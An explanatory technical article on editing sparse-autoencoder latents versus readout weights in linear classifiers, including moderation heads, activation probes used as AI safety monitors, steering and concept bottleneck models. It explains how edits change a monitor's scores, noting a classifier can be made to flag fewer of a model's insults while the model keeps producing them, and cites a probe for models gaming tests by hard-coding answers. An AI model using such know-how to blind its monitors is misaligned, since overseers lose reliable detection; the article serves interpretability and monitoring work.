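# Editing a latent feature or editing a readout weight: when the two are equal and when they are not

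## Latents, readout weights and the two ways to edit a classifier

A linear classifier decides whether an input, represented as a list of numbers, belongs to a category. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the products, and puts the input in the category if the total is high enough. A spam filter can work this way, and so can the monitors that AI companies attach to large language models to catch people seeking help with weapons.

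Each piece of evidence in the classifier's total is a latent, which is a number that describes the input, multiplied by a readout weight. An engineer can change the total by editing either one, and doubling the latent gives the same total as doubling the weight. How far the two edits are interchangeable in practice, and how far knowing a detector's weights tells an engineer how to change the behaviour it detects, depends on the classifier and on what the engineer wants to change.

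### Activations, latents and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds one long vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. A single entry in this vector seldom means anything by itself. The usual explanation, given in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), is that a model represents many concepts in vectors of limited length, so each entry has to help represent several unrelated ones.

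A latent is one internal number that a classifier reads, and in the favourable case it does mean something, such as how strongly a message insults someone. The usual tool for getting such numbers out of an activation is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of a very large stock. It has two halves. The encoder turns the activation x into a vector of latents z, and the decoder turns the latents back into an approximation of the activation, x̂:

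z = f(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

The function f removes weak values. In the SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen use, it sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the number of active latents. Each latent has its own row in W_dec, called its decoder direction. An active latent adds this vector, multiplied by the latent's value, to the reconstruction.

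People name these latents after training, based on the texts on which each one is active. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o for this in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. A label such as "insult" is therefore a hypothesis about a latent, and if the label is wrong, an edit based on it can fail even when the arithmetic is correct.

Classification requires only the encoder. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector of personal data that Goodfire, an interpretability company, built for the Japanese technology firm Rakuten. Its encoder turns activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, into 32,768 latents, which a classifier takes as input. The decoder is needed when someone wants to write an edited latent into the language model.

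### From a score to a verdict

With latents z, readout weights w and a constant b, the bias, a linear classifier computes

score = w·z + b = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

The size of a weight determines how strongly its latent affects the score, and the sign determines whether the latent raises or lowers it. The bias is the score of an input whose latents are all zero. In a film-review example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), each positive word has a weight of 2.5 and each negative word a weight of −5, so one "awful" cancels two "greats". Jurafsky and Martin write x for the features and z for the score. Their features are simple counts, but an SAE latent has the same role in the formula.

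The score can be any real number, and the classifier converts it to a probability between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The score is also called the logit because it equals the logarithm of the odds. The sigmoid is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. Raising the score from 0 to 1 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 4 to 5 lifts the probability only from 0.98 to 0.99. The same change in score can therefore change the probability a lot for one message and very little for another, so it is safer to compare edits by how much they change the score.

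To turn a probability into a verdict, somebody has to choose a threshold above which the system flags the input. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* argues against defaulting to 0.5, the value textbooks start from. A filter that acts at 0.5 gives bad results if only 0.01% of emails are spam, or if losing a legitimate email is worse than letting spam through. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a study of detectors for harmful requests, reports that a threshold chosen on one dataset does not transfer to another. Raising the threshold has the same effect on verdicts as lowering the bias. Both changes apply to every message, whether or not it contains an insult, while editing a latent or its weight is more selective.

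Many of the classifiers discussed here are probes, which are small classifiers that developers train on a language model's activations. A linear probe uses the formula above with the raw activation in place of the latents. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use one as the first stage of Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful information past a model's safeguards). Probes add almost no compute, because the monitored model computes its activations anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, report that probes use about a million times less compute than monitors that are themselves language models. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They therefore recommend using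 probes as a first filter, followed by a check that uses more compute.

An SAE probe puts the encoder between the activation and the classifier, but the classifier need not be linear. Goodfire's detector ends in a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, which has no readout weights to edit. Zhang and colleagues put a linear layer directly on SAE latents to build a reward model, a network that grades a language model's answers. The grade is the sum of each latent times its weight, which makes this about the purest case of the formula in a working system.

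### Two heads and two messages

A moderation system usually judges each text on several categories. Each category has its own output head, the part of the classifier that produces its score. (This is different from an attention head, which weighs tokens against each other.) According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), its moderation model returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the Singapore government's moderation classifier, in which six category heads and a seventh head for "safe or unsafe" all use the same representation of the text.

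A toy version with three latents, two linear heads and invented numbers is small enough to work through by hand. The latents measure insult, threat and quotation. The heads are harassment and violence. OpenAI defines harassment as harassing language towards any target, and violence as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. Quotation has a negative weight in both heads because moderation policies often allow people to repeat abuse in order to discuss it. For example, the taxonomy in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023), written for an earlier OpenAI system, does not count hate speech as undesired when the writer quotes it to comment on it.

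| | Insult | Threat | Quotation | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment weights | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Violence weights | 0.5 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Latents of message A | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | |
| Latents of message B | 1 | 1 | 0 | |

Message A quotes an insult: somebody reports what a colleague called them. Message B insults and threatens its reader directly. For message A the two scores are

harassment: 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0 − 1 × 1 − 2 = 0

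violence: 0.5 × 1.5 + 3 × 0 − 1 × 1 − 2 = −2.25

and for message B

harassment: 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 − 1 × 0 − 2 = 1

violence: 0.5 × 1 + 3 × 1 − 1 × 0 − 2 = 1.5

The sigmoid turns these into probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10 for message A, and 0.73 and 0.82 for message B. With a threshold of 0.5, message B gets both flags. Message A's probability of harassment is exactly at the threshold. Jurafsky and Martin's rule requires more than 0.5, so message A isn't flagged, but any increase would change that. Without the quotation latent, message A would score 1 for harassment, the same as message B.

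### Two edits, one score

A moderation team might find message A too close to being flagged. False alarms on innocent text are a nuisance, and the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful. Suppose the team decides that insults influence the harassment head too much and wants to halve that influence.

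It can make a latent edit, which changes the value of a latent and leaves the weights alone. Halving the insult latent from 1.5 to 0.75 gives

2 × 0.75 − 1 − 2 = −1.5

Or it can make a weight edit, which changes the classifier and leaves the latents alone. Halving the harassment weight on insult from 2 to 1 gives

1 × 1.5 − 1 − 2 = −1.5

Either way, the probability of harassment falls from 0.50 to 0.18. You can't tell from the new score alone which edit the team made, because halving either factor gives the same product.

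Halving is a scaling edit, which multiplies a latent by a factor. Engineers also use additive edits, which add a constant to a latent, and clamping edits, which fix it at a chosen value whatever the input. An additive edit of −0.75 or a clamp at 0.75 would also have brought message A to −1.5. On message B, where the insult latent starts at 1, halving changes the latent to 0.5, the additive edit changes it to 0.25, and the clamp changes it to 0.75. Agreement on a single message is therefore weak evidence that two edits are the same.

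The latent edit and the weight edit also differ in meaning. Halving the latent changes the description of one message, treating it as half as insulting as the encoder found it. Halving the weight keeps that description and changes the policy, so that insults count for less towards harassment. The insult latent feeds both heads, so editing it can affect both, while editing the harassment weight affects only the harassment head.

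Because both edits give −1.5, either can replace the other for this message and this head. To know whether the replacement also works for all messages, for a nonlinear classifier, or for a system with several heads, one has to check each case separately by looking at how that classifier computes its score.

### Changing a verdict and changing a model

So far, every edit has been made inside the classifier. "Steering" with latents is often meant to change what the monitored language model writes instead. People confuse the two aims because the same latent, with the same label, can be used for both.

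A monitoring classifier ordinarily reads the text or a copy of the model's activations and sends nothing back to the model. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide tells developers who request moderation scores along with a generated reply that "The model still generates normally." It tells them to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. People write the rule that determines what happens after a verdict. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule for Google's model, under which the system can run a countermeasure instead of simply continuing to generate if a probe's score exceeds the threshold. In Anthropic's system, a flag from the first stage sends the exchange to a classifier that needs more compute. A changed verdict may therefore change what a user sees, but given the same input, the language model would still compute the same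 activations and next-word probabilities.

To change the model itself, somebody has to write to its activations while it runs, and this is what steering means. Jørgensen and Hansen set out one common procedure. They encode the activation x, clamp one latent to a chosen value α, decode the result, add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct in the first place, and pass the edited activation on through the remaining layers. Most of the terms cancel, and what remains is

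edited activation = x + (α − z_j)·d_j

where z_j is the old value of the latent and d_j its decoder direction. If the insult latent goes from 1.5 to 0.75, the model's activation changes by −0.75 times the decoder direction for insult. The harassment weight of 2 appears nowhere in the calculation. Whether a detector's weights can nevertheless point to a good steering direction is an empirical question, and the models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) give grounds for caution: within the family of directions it compares, the one that detects a concept best is not the one that steers it best.

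A reward model is a kind of classifier whose scores developers use as a training signal. A weight edit in a system like that of Zhang and colleagues directly changes only those scores, but it could change the language model indirectly, through further training.

Mixing up the two aims can do harm. If the team wants fewer false alarms on users who quote an insult, lowering the harassment score is the right kind of change, and the language model can stay as it is. But if the insults come from the model and the team wants them to stop, halving the insult latent inside the classifier, or halving its weight, would only lower the scores. The model would keep insulting people, and the classifier would flag fewer of its insults.

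## Why the two edits give the same score in a linear classifier

Halving the insult latent and halving its harassment weight both took message A to −1.5. To find out whether the two edits agree on every message, it helps to write down what each one does to the formula. A latent edit turns the score into w·z′ + b, where z′ stands for the new latents, and a weight edit turns it into w′·z + b′. (The bias counts as one of the classifier's weights here, because several of the results below need it.) The edits are equal when

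w·z′ + b = w′·z + b′

for every z that the encoder can produce.

### Scaling, adding and clamping

If latent i is multiplied by a factor k, its term in the sum becomes w_i × (k·z_i), which equals (k·w_i) × z_i, and no other term changes. Scaling a latent therefore gives the same score as scaling its weight by the same factor, for any message. For example, message B has a harassment score of 1. Halving its insult latent gives 2 × 0.5 + 1 − 2 = 0, and halving the weight instead gives 1 × 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Setting k to 0 removes the latent from the score, which researchers call ablation.

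If the engineer instead adds a constant δ to the latent, the term becomes

w_i(z_i + δ) = w_i·z_i + w_i·δ

Adding δ to latent i changes every message's score by the same amount, w_i·δ, so changing the bias from b to b + w_i·δ and leaving w_i alone has the same effect. For example, subtracting 0.75 from the insult latent is equivalent to lowering the harassment bias from −2 to −3.5. Message A's score falls from 0 to −1.5, and message B's falls from 1 to −0.5. The score of a message with no insult also falls by 1.5.

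An additive edit shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking of the messages stays the same. It therefore can't change the AUROC, a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, which depends only on the ranking. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harassing message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The team could have got the same verdicts by leaving the latent alone and raising the score threshold from 0 to 1.5, which means flagging at a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.5.

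This holds only if the edit adds the constant on every input. An SAE latent is zero on most inputs and never negative, so an engineer might subtract 0.75 but stop at zero, or add δ only where the latent is already active. The change in score then differs between messages, the ranking can change, and in general no fixed set of weights reproduces the edit.

Clamping latent i at c makes its term in the score w_i·c for every message. Setting w_i to 0 and adding w_i·c to the bias gives the same score. With the insult latent clamped at 0.75, the harassment head behaves as if its insult weight were 0 and its bias −0.5, so message A scores −1.5 and message B scores 0.5.

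Clamping can change the ranking. A message with an insult latent of 2 and all other latents at 0 scores 2 before clamping, above message B, and −0.5 after, below it. The choice of c doesn't affect the new ranking, because c changes only the bias, which is the same for every message. Every clamp gives the same ranking as deleting the latent, so clamps at 0, 0.75 and 3 all have the same AUROC.

### Edits that mix latents

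An edit can also combine latents. A moderation team might decide that half of every threat should count as insult too, and replace the insult latent z₁ with z₁ + 0.5·z₂. Any edit of this kind is a linear map, which multiplies the list of latents by a matrix A. The score then contains

w·(Az) = (Aᵀw)·z

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The identity holds because both sides add up the same products w_i·A_ij·z_j and only group them differently. For the harassment head, the new weight on threat is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the other weights stay as they were. Message B scores 2 × 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 2 with the edited latents, and 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 − 2 = 2 with the edited weights.

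Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, give the same rule for a whole layer of a network. If an edit turns the layer's input h into Mh + s, then changing the layer's weights from W to WM and its bias from b to b + Ws gives the same output. A classifier with one output is a layer whose W has a single row. They also state that an edit can be replaced by a change to the weights and bias exactly when it is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant.

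Zhu and Khalili use the rule for steering. They train a probe for a concept and move the activation in the direction that raises the probe's score fastest. For a linear probe, this direction is the same everywhere, so the edit adds a constant vector. For a quadratic probe, which also multiplies pairs of activation entries, the direction depends on the activation, but the edit is still affine and can be folded into the model's weights. Zhu and Khalili prove that no smooth probe beyond the quadratic gives an affine edit, so with a more complicated probe the model has to recompute the direction at every token.

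The condition for a classifier with one output is slightly weaker than for a layer, since only the weighted sum w·z′ has to be affine. An edit may therefore change latents with a weight of zero in any way. Some plausible edits still don't meet this condition. Suppose the team halves the insult latent only when the quotation latent is active, so that quoted insults count for less. Message A falls to −1.5 and message B stays at 1. Changing the quotation weight from −1 to −2.5 has the same effect on both messages. But for a message that quotes a milder insult, with an insult latent of 0.5 and a quotation latent of 1, the latent edit gives −2.5 and the weight edit gives −3.5. No choice of weights works for every message, because the size of the discount depends on the insult and quotation latents together, and a linear classifier has no term that depends on both.

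These are the edits that do have an exact equal:

| Latent edit | Equal edit to the weights and bias | Ranking of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply z_i by k | w_i becomes k·w_i | Can change |
| Add δ to z_i on every input | b becomes b + w_i·δ | Stays the same |
| Clamp z_i at c | w_i becomes 0 and b becomes b + w_i·c | Can change, but is the same for every c |
| Replace z with Az | w becomes Aᵀw | Can change |
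| Replace z with Az + s | w becomes Aᵀw and b becomes b + w·s | Can change, but is the same for every s |

Every row assumes that nobody retrains the classifier after editing the latents. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, show that retraining matters for projections, linear maps that they use to delete the directions in a representation that reveal a concept such as gender. Two projections can delete the same directions but change the rest of the representation differently. With a frozen classifier they typically lead to different predictions, as the Aᵀw rule implies, but if someone refits the classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the predictions become identical. By the same reasoning, if an engineer doubles a latent and retrains without regularisation, training halves the weight and restores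 every score. With a penalty, the scores don't fully return to their old values, because the doubled latent achieves the same effect with a smaller weight, which is penalised less.

### Where the match is lopsided

Every latent edit in the table has an equal weight edit, but finding a latent edit equal to a given weight edit is less straightforward. Suppose the encoder also produces a profanity latent, to which the harassment head gives a weight of 0. Changing this latent doesn't affect the harassment score, because the classifier multiplies it by 0. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 makes profanity count toward the score. To get the same result by editing latents, the team would have to add profanity to a latent with a nonzero weight. For example, they could add a quarter of the profanity latent to the insult latent, whose weight of 2 would turn the quarter into 0.5, but the insult latent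 would then no longer measure insults alone.

The two kinds of edit also affect different messages. Changing w_i by some amount changes the score by that amount times z_i, so the score stays the same where the latent is zero. Adding δ to the latent changes every message's score by w_i·δ. For example, if a message contains a threat but no insult and has a harassment score of −1, halving the insult weight leaves the score at −1, while subtracting 0.75 from the insult latent moves it to −2.5. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) notes the same difference inside language models. Amplifying a direction in the activations strengthens a feature that is already there but cannot induce an absent one, whereas adding a constant vector has an effect whatever the activation contains. Scaling is therefore more selective for a moderation team with too many false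 alarms on insults.

Many different latent edits can reproduce the same weight edit. Halving the insult weight lowers message A's score by 1.5. So does taking 0.75 off the insult latent, adding 1.5 to the quotation latent, or taking 0.5 off insult while adding 0.5 to quotation. Any list of changes Δz with w·Δz = −1.5 works, and with n latents this single equation leaves n − 1 directions free. Edits that have to work for all messages at once aren't unique either, because a matrix A has n² entries and the requirement Aᵀw = w′ fixes only n combinations of them. But if the latents vary enough from message to message, exactly one pair of w′ and b′ matches a given latent edit on all messages. You therefore can't tell from the harassment score which latent edit somebody made, although you usually could from the score of a head with other weights, such as violence.

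Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument about language models. A small change to an activation changes the model's output approximately linearly, so adding a direction to which the output is insensitive to a steering vector gives the same result. In a linear classifier the approximation is exact. To test the idea, they steered two small models, from the Llama and Qwen families, towards five traits such as politeness, and then added random directions at right angles to the steering vector. The average difference in the measured trait was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 that they treat as negligible. Because they chose the directions at random rather than for having no effect on the output, the experiment shows only that a random extra direction usually matters little,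 which is weaker than the theorem.

### Editing features when the classifier reads activations

So far the classifier has read the latents. A probe that reads the raw activation h has the score w·h + b. It has one weight for each entry of h, but no weights for the SAE features an engineer may want to edit.

Changing feature l from z_l to z_l′ adds (z_l′ − z_l)·d_l to the activation, where d_l is the feature's decoder direction. The score therefore changes by

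(z_l′ − z_l) × (w·d_l)

Here w·d_l replaces w_i. It is the feature's effective weight, the change in score per unit of the latent, even though nobody trained the probe on that latent. Adding δ to the feature on every input has the same effect as changing the bias by δ(w·d_l), as in the table.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, use effective weights to find out which SAE features a probe reads. They took a probe that distinguishes true from false statements, trained on activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and ablated the 16 features with the largest effective weights. This shifted the probe's readout by 16% on average. Ablating a second set of 16, chosen by both effective weight and how strongly each feature fires, shifted the readout by 40%. The two sets shared only three features. How strongly a feature fires matters because scaling it by k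 changes the score by (k − 1) × z_l × (w·d_l), which is zero when the feature is inactive, however large its effective weight.

To express scaling as a weight edit, one has to write the latent in terms of h. Assume for the moment that the encoder is linear, so that z_l = e_l·h + a_l, with e_l the encoder's weights for this feature and a_l its bias. Substituting this into the change in score gives

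w′ = w + (k − 1)(w·d_l)·e_l

b′ = b + (k − 1)(w·d_l)·a_l

Clamping the feature at c works the same way, with w′ = w − (w·d_l)·e_l and b′ = b + (w·d_l)(c − a_l). To edit several features at once, one adds their corrections.

The formula contains both e_l and d_l, which fits the account in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), where a feature is the pair of them. The decoder direction determines how much the probe's weights change, and the encoder vector determines in which direction. Using d_l for both would give w′ = w + (k − 1)(w·d_l)·d_l, which is exact for a different edit, the amplification that Glass and colleagues describe. That edit measures a concept by projecting the activation onto d_l and has no encoder. The formula for scaling a latent needs e_l even if the decoder rows better represent what a feature means, as Jørgensen and Hansen hold. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) uses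 another rule, rescaling classifier weights by the size of the decoder's entries, which is also not equal to scaling the latent.

As an example, suppose the activation has two entries, with w = (1, 2), b = 0, d_l = (0, 1), e_l = (−0.5, 1) and a_l = −0.5. The effective weight is 2. For the activation (1, 2), the latent is −0.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 1 and the score is 5. Halving the feature lowers the score by 0.5 × 1 × 2, to 4. The formula gives w′ = (1.5, 1) and b′ = 0.5, so the edited probe's score is 1.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 4, the same as when the feature is halved.

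Real SAE encoders, however, are nonlinear. A ReLU encoder replaces negative values with zero. For the activation (3, 1), the sum e_l·h + a_l is −1, so a ReLU encoder outputs 0, meaning the feature is absent. Halving the feature therefore leaves the score at 5. But the edited probe gives 4.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 6, so a weight edit meant to weaken the feature raises the score of an input that doesn't contain it.

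No single weight vector is right for all inputs, because the folded weights are right where the feature is active and the original weights are right where it is inactive. With a ReLU encoder, whether the feature is active depends only on its own value. A TopK encoder keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so a feature can also become inactive because other features grew. The formula holds only while the set of active features stays the same, and in an SAE this set varies between texts.

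To get the exact result for all inputs, an engineer can leave w and b unchanged and add (k − 1)(w·d_l)·z_l to the score, with z_l computed by the real encoder. This requires running at least part of the encoder alongside the probe, and the combined classifier is no longer linear in h.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

An SAE reconstructs the activation imperfectly. Writing ε for the part it misses and b_dec for the decoder's bias, the activation is the sum of all the terms z_l·d_l, plus b_dec, plus ε. The probe's score therefore splits into

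score = Σ z_l(w·d_l) + w·b_dec + w·ε + b

The effective weights account only for the sum over features, not for w·ε. Jørgensen and Hansen add the reconstruction error ε back after editing, so w·ε stays the same and the effective weights give the exact change in score, however poor the SAE is. If the probe is instead applied to the reconstruction alone, its score is off by w·ε before any edit, so even scaling a feature by 1 would change some classifications.

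Adding ε back keeps the arithmetic exact, but ε can contribute most of the score, and feature edits cannot change that contribution. Tiwari and colleagues examined a second probe, which reads activations from Qwen3-8B and detects code that passes the visible tests by hard-coding their answers. The probe's margin, which is its score without the bias, was 3.84 on the raw activations. Only 1.00 of this came from the SAE reconstruction, and the other 2.84, or 74%, came from ε. They then ablated the 50 features that best accounted for the probe's score. When the probe read the reconstruction, 32.7% of its predictions flipped. When it read the raw activations with the same features removed, only 2.1% flipped. Anyone planning to edit a probe through SAE features can make this comparison beforehand with just the probe, the SAE and some sample texts.

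### Steering as a change of bias

The layers inside a language model contain the same formula as the classifier, with many outputs in place of one. Such a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this to put steering and fine-tuning into one equation:

h_out = (W + m₁·ΔW)·h_in + (b + m₂·Δb)

The numbers m₁ and m₂ set the strength of the intervention. Activation steering that adds a fixed vector changes only the bias. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that freezes W and adds to it the product of two thin trained matrices, changes only the weight matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer can change both. As with adding and scaling in the table, a steering vector shifts the layer's output by the same amount on every input, while the shift from LoRA depends on the input.

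Steering by adding a fixed vector changes only the bias, but some other methods that people call steering also change the weights. For example, clamping an SAE feature changes the activation by an amount that depends on how active the feature already was. Where the feature is active, clamping therefore changes both the weights and the bias.

A layer can absorb a constant offset into its bias, or into an extra parameter if it has no bias. Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into weights, which seems to contradict the equation. By "weights" they mean the matrices that multiply the input, and in that sense they are right, because no matrix produces the same output shift for every input. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, count the bias among the parameters.

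The analogy with a linear classifier holds only up to the layer's output. Changing a classifier's bias only moves its threshold, but a language model passes the shifted activation through many nonlinear layers. Xu and colleagues measured the effect on the final output of Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave each model pairs of answers, one showing a trait such as power-seeking and the other showing its opposite, and computed the log-odds of the first against the second. A linear classifier's score would rise linearly with m. The models' log-odds did so only for small m and then levelled off, whether the intervention was steering, LoRA or single-layer fine-tuning. The total probability that the models gave to the two answers was highest near m = 0 and fell as the intervention grew stronger, a sign that they were losing the ability to answer sensibly.

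Xu and colleagues propose that the levelling-off occurs because strong interventions push activations out of the region that the later layers were trained on. A curve based on this idea fits most of their data closely (R² above 0.95), but it has enough free parameters to fit many smooth shapes. The fit is therefore better evidence for the levelling-off than for this explanation of it.

Restricting an intervention to the bias lowered the score surprisingly little. On a test of whether Gemma could be made to show a particular personality tendency, the unmodified model scored 50%. Standard fine-tuning of one layer and LoRA both reached 100%, and a steering vector trained with the same objective reached 97%. A steering vector computed without training, as the difference between average activations, reached only 53%.

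## Systems that edit features or weights, and what they measured

Researchers have made both kinds of edit in concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers built with named latents so that people can inspect and correct the models. A network first turns the image into a list of latents, one for each concept, such as "a hat" or "a green color". A linear layer then computes a score for each class from the latents, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Developers choose the concepts first and train the network to match them, whereas people have to name SAE latents after training.

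The original concept bottleneck model, by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues (2020), needed training images that people had labelled with concepts. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), removed this requirement. It took its concepts from the language model GPT-3 and trained the concept layer with CLIP, a model that measures how well a description fits an image. Its largest classifier uses 4,505 concepts to sort photographs from the standard ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes, with about 72% accuracy.

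### One image or every image

The ImageNet classifier mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a type of hat. The latent for "a hat" was 2.70, although the picture contained no hat. When Oikarinen and colleagues set the latent to 0, the prediction changed to strainer. They standardise every concept to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training images, so a value of 0 means that a picture is about as hat-like as the average training image, not that it contains no hat.

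Setting the latent to 0 (a clamp) gives this picture the same scores as setting the weight on "a hat" to 0 in all 1,000 classes. The researchers applied the clamp to this picture only, so every other picture keeps its scores. The weight edit would apply to all pictures, and the classifier could no longer use hats as evidence for any class, even when the picture shows a real poke bonnet.

For errors of another kind, they did edit the weights. The classifier labelled a hamper as a shopping basket, even though the latent for "made of rope or string" was high, as it should have been. Hampers are more often woven than shopping baskets, so this concept should have counted for more. The researchers therefore raised its weight for hamper by Δw and lowered its weight for shopping basket by the same amount. If the latent has the value z, each score moves by Δw·z, and the gap between them closes by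 twice that. To overturn a gap of Δa and leave the correct class ahead by a margin m, the change has to be

Δw = (Δa + m) / (2z)

With a gap of 1, a margin of 0.5 and a latent of 3, for example, Δw is 0.25.

Five edits like this changed 10 of the final layer's 4.5 million weights. On the validation images, they corrected 38 predictions and broke 17, which raised accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. Only 500 of those images belong to the ten affected classes, and accuracy on them rose by 4.2 percentage points. The researchers had selected edits they found to be beneficial, so a typical edit might do worse. Each edit changed about eleven predictions, though the researchers had designed it for a single image.

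Standardising the concepts adds to this spillover. A standardised latent is almost never exactly 0, so changing its weight affects nearly every picture, whereas changing the weight of an SAE latent does not affect most inputs. If a picture looks less like rope than average, its rope latent is negative, so raising that latent's weight for hamper lowers the picture's hamper score.

The two repairs suggest when to use each edit. The strainer had a wrong latent, so the researchers corrected it. The hamper's latents were right but the classifier still misclassified the image, so they changed the weights. Somebody has to check the latents against the picture to tell which case applies.

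Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call an edit to one input local and an edit to the whole model global. They tested global edits on classifiers that had learned a misleading association. In one scenario, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, but no test picture of a table did. They set the dog concept's weight for the table class to 0. Across ten scenarios, such edits raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. When they also scaled up the class's remaining positive weights to keep the total the same, accuracy reached 75.0%. Fine-tuning on pictures like those in the test gave 85.9%.

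About two thirds of the improvement to 75.0% therefore came from the rescaling, which uses no information about dogs. Deleting a large positive weight lowers the table score on many pictures but leaves the other classes' scores unchanged, so the classifier predicts "table" too rarely, and rescaling compensates for this. An engineer who ablates a feature in a classifier with competing classes may need a similar correction.

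In a second experiment, 30 volunteers with a background in machine learning chose which concepts to delete. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for a class, but didn't know what was wrong with the training pictures. They spent about 34 seconds on each scenario and deleted between three and four concepts on average. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. The concept names therefore helped the volunteers choose which weights to remove.

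Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built a version with a second linear path, which runs from the raw activations to the output and bypasses the concepts. Like the reconstruction error in an SAE probe, this path carries information that edits to the concepts don't change. In the ten scenarios, deleting and rescaling took this version only to 71.3%, from almost the same starting point. The researchers suggest that information about the dog survived in the bypass. In the experiment with volunteers, however, the gain was similar with the bypass (9.4 points) and without it (9.9 points). How much a bypass weakens an edit seems to depend on the classifier and the concept, so it has to be measured each time.

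### Correcting the latents of a whole test set

A local edit can also be repeated on many inputs, with a different correction for each. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this for every ImageNet test picture. They used an object detector to list concepts present in each picture, then added a fixed amount to the latents of those concepts. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. The edit corrected 41% of the wrong predictions and changed 2.7% of the correct ones. On bird photographs, accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%, but the edit changed 9.9% of the correct predictions.

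To test whether the meaning of the concepts mattered, Shi and colleagues shuffled the concept labels and repeated the edit. This raised the same number of latents for each picture, but the wrong ones. Accuracy fell slightly on ImageNet, to 81.08%, and sharply on the birds, to 53.54%, so raising arbitrary latents doesn't help.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. For each training picture, the researchers asked the detector only about concepts that belong to the picture's true class. If they labelled the test pictures the same way, the edit raised only concepts that belong to the correct class, which hints at the answer. Shuffling removes both this hint and the concepts' meaning, so the control can't show how much each contributed to the gain. A moderation team that doesn't yet know the right verdict would not have this hint.

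In this classifier, doubling a latent and doubling its weight are also no longer equal. The classifier computes each class's weights from the class's name with a text encoder, instead of storing fixed weights. It multiplies each image latent by the matching text entry, adds up only the largest products, and divides the sum by the lengths of the image and text vectors. Doubling an image latent lengthens the image vector, which reduces the scores of all classes by the same factor, while doubling a text entry lengthens only that class's vector. The products are the same either way, but the ranking of the classes can differ.

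One of their repairs works like a weight edit, although it looks like a latent edit. The classifier wrongly predicted "barbershop" because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", so the researchers set the barbershop entry for this concept to 0 on the text side. The text entries act as readout weights here, so if someone kept this change, the sign would no longer count as evidence in any picture, including pictures of real barbershops.

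### One weight in a reward model

SARM, the reward model of Zhang and colleagues, applies a linear head to SAE latents. They trained a TopK SAE on activations from the middle of a Llama model, using only the last token of each sentence because they wanted features that describe whole sentences. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the SAE has 49,152 features, at most 144 of them active at once. They then removed the layers above the SAE and attached the head, which has one weight per feature and computes an answer's score from the latents at its last token.

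To train the grades, they used about 80,000 pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where r is the grade. The loss falls as the chosen answer's grade rises above the other's. The encoder stayed fixed during this training, but the layers below it kept learning, so a feature could come to respond to different texts than before. Zhang and colleagues named the features after training, and the names therefore describe the finished model.

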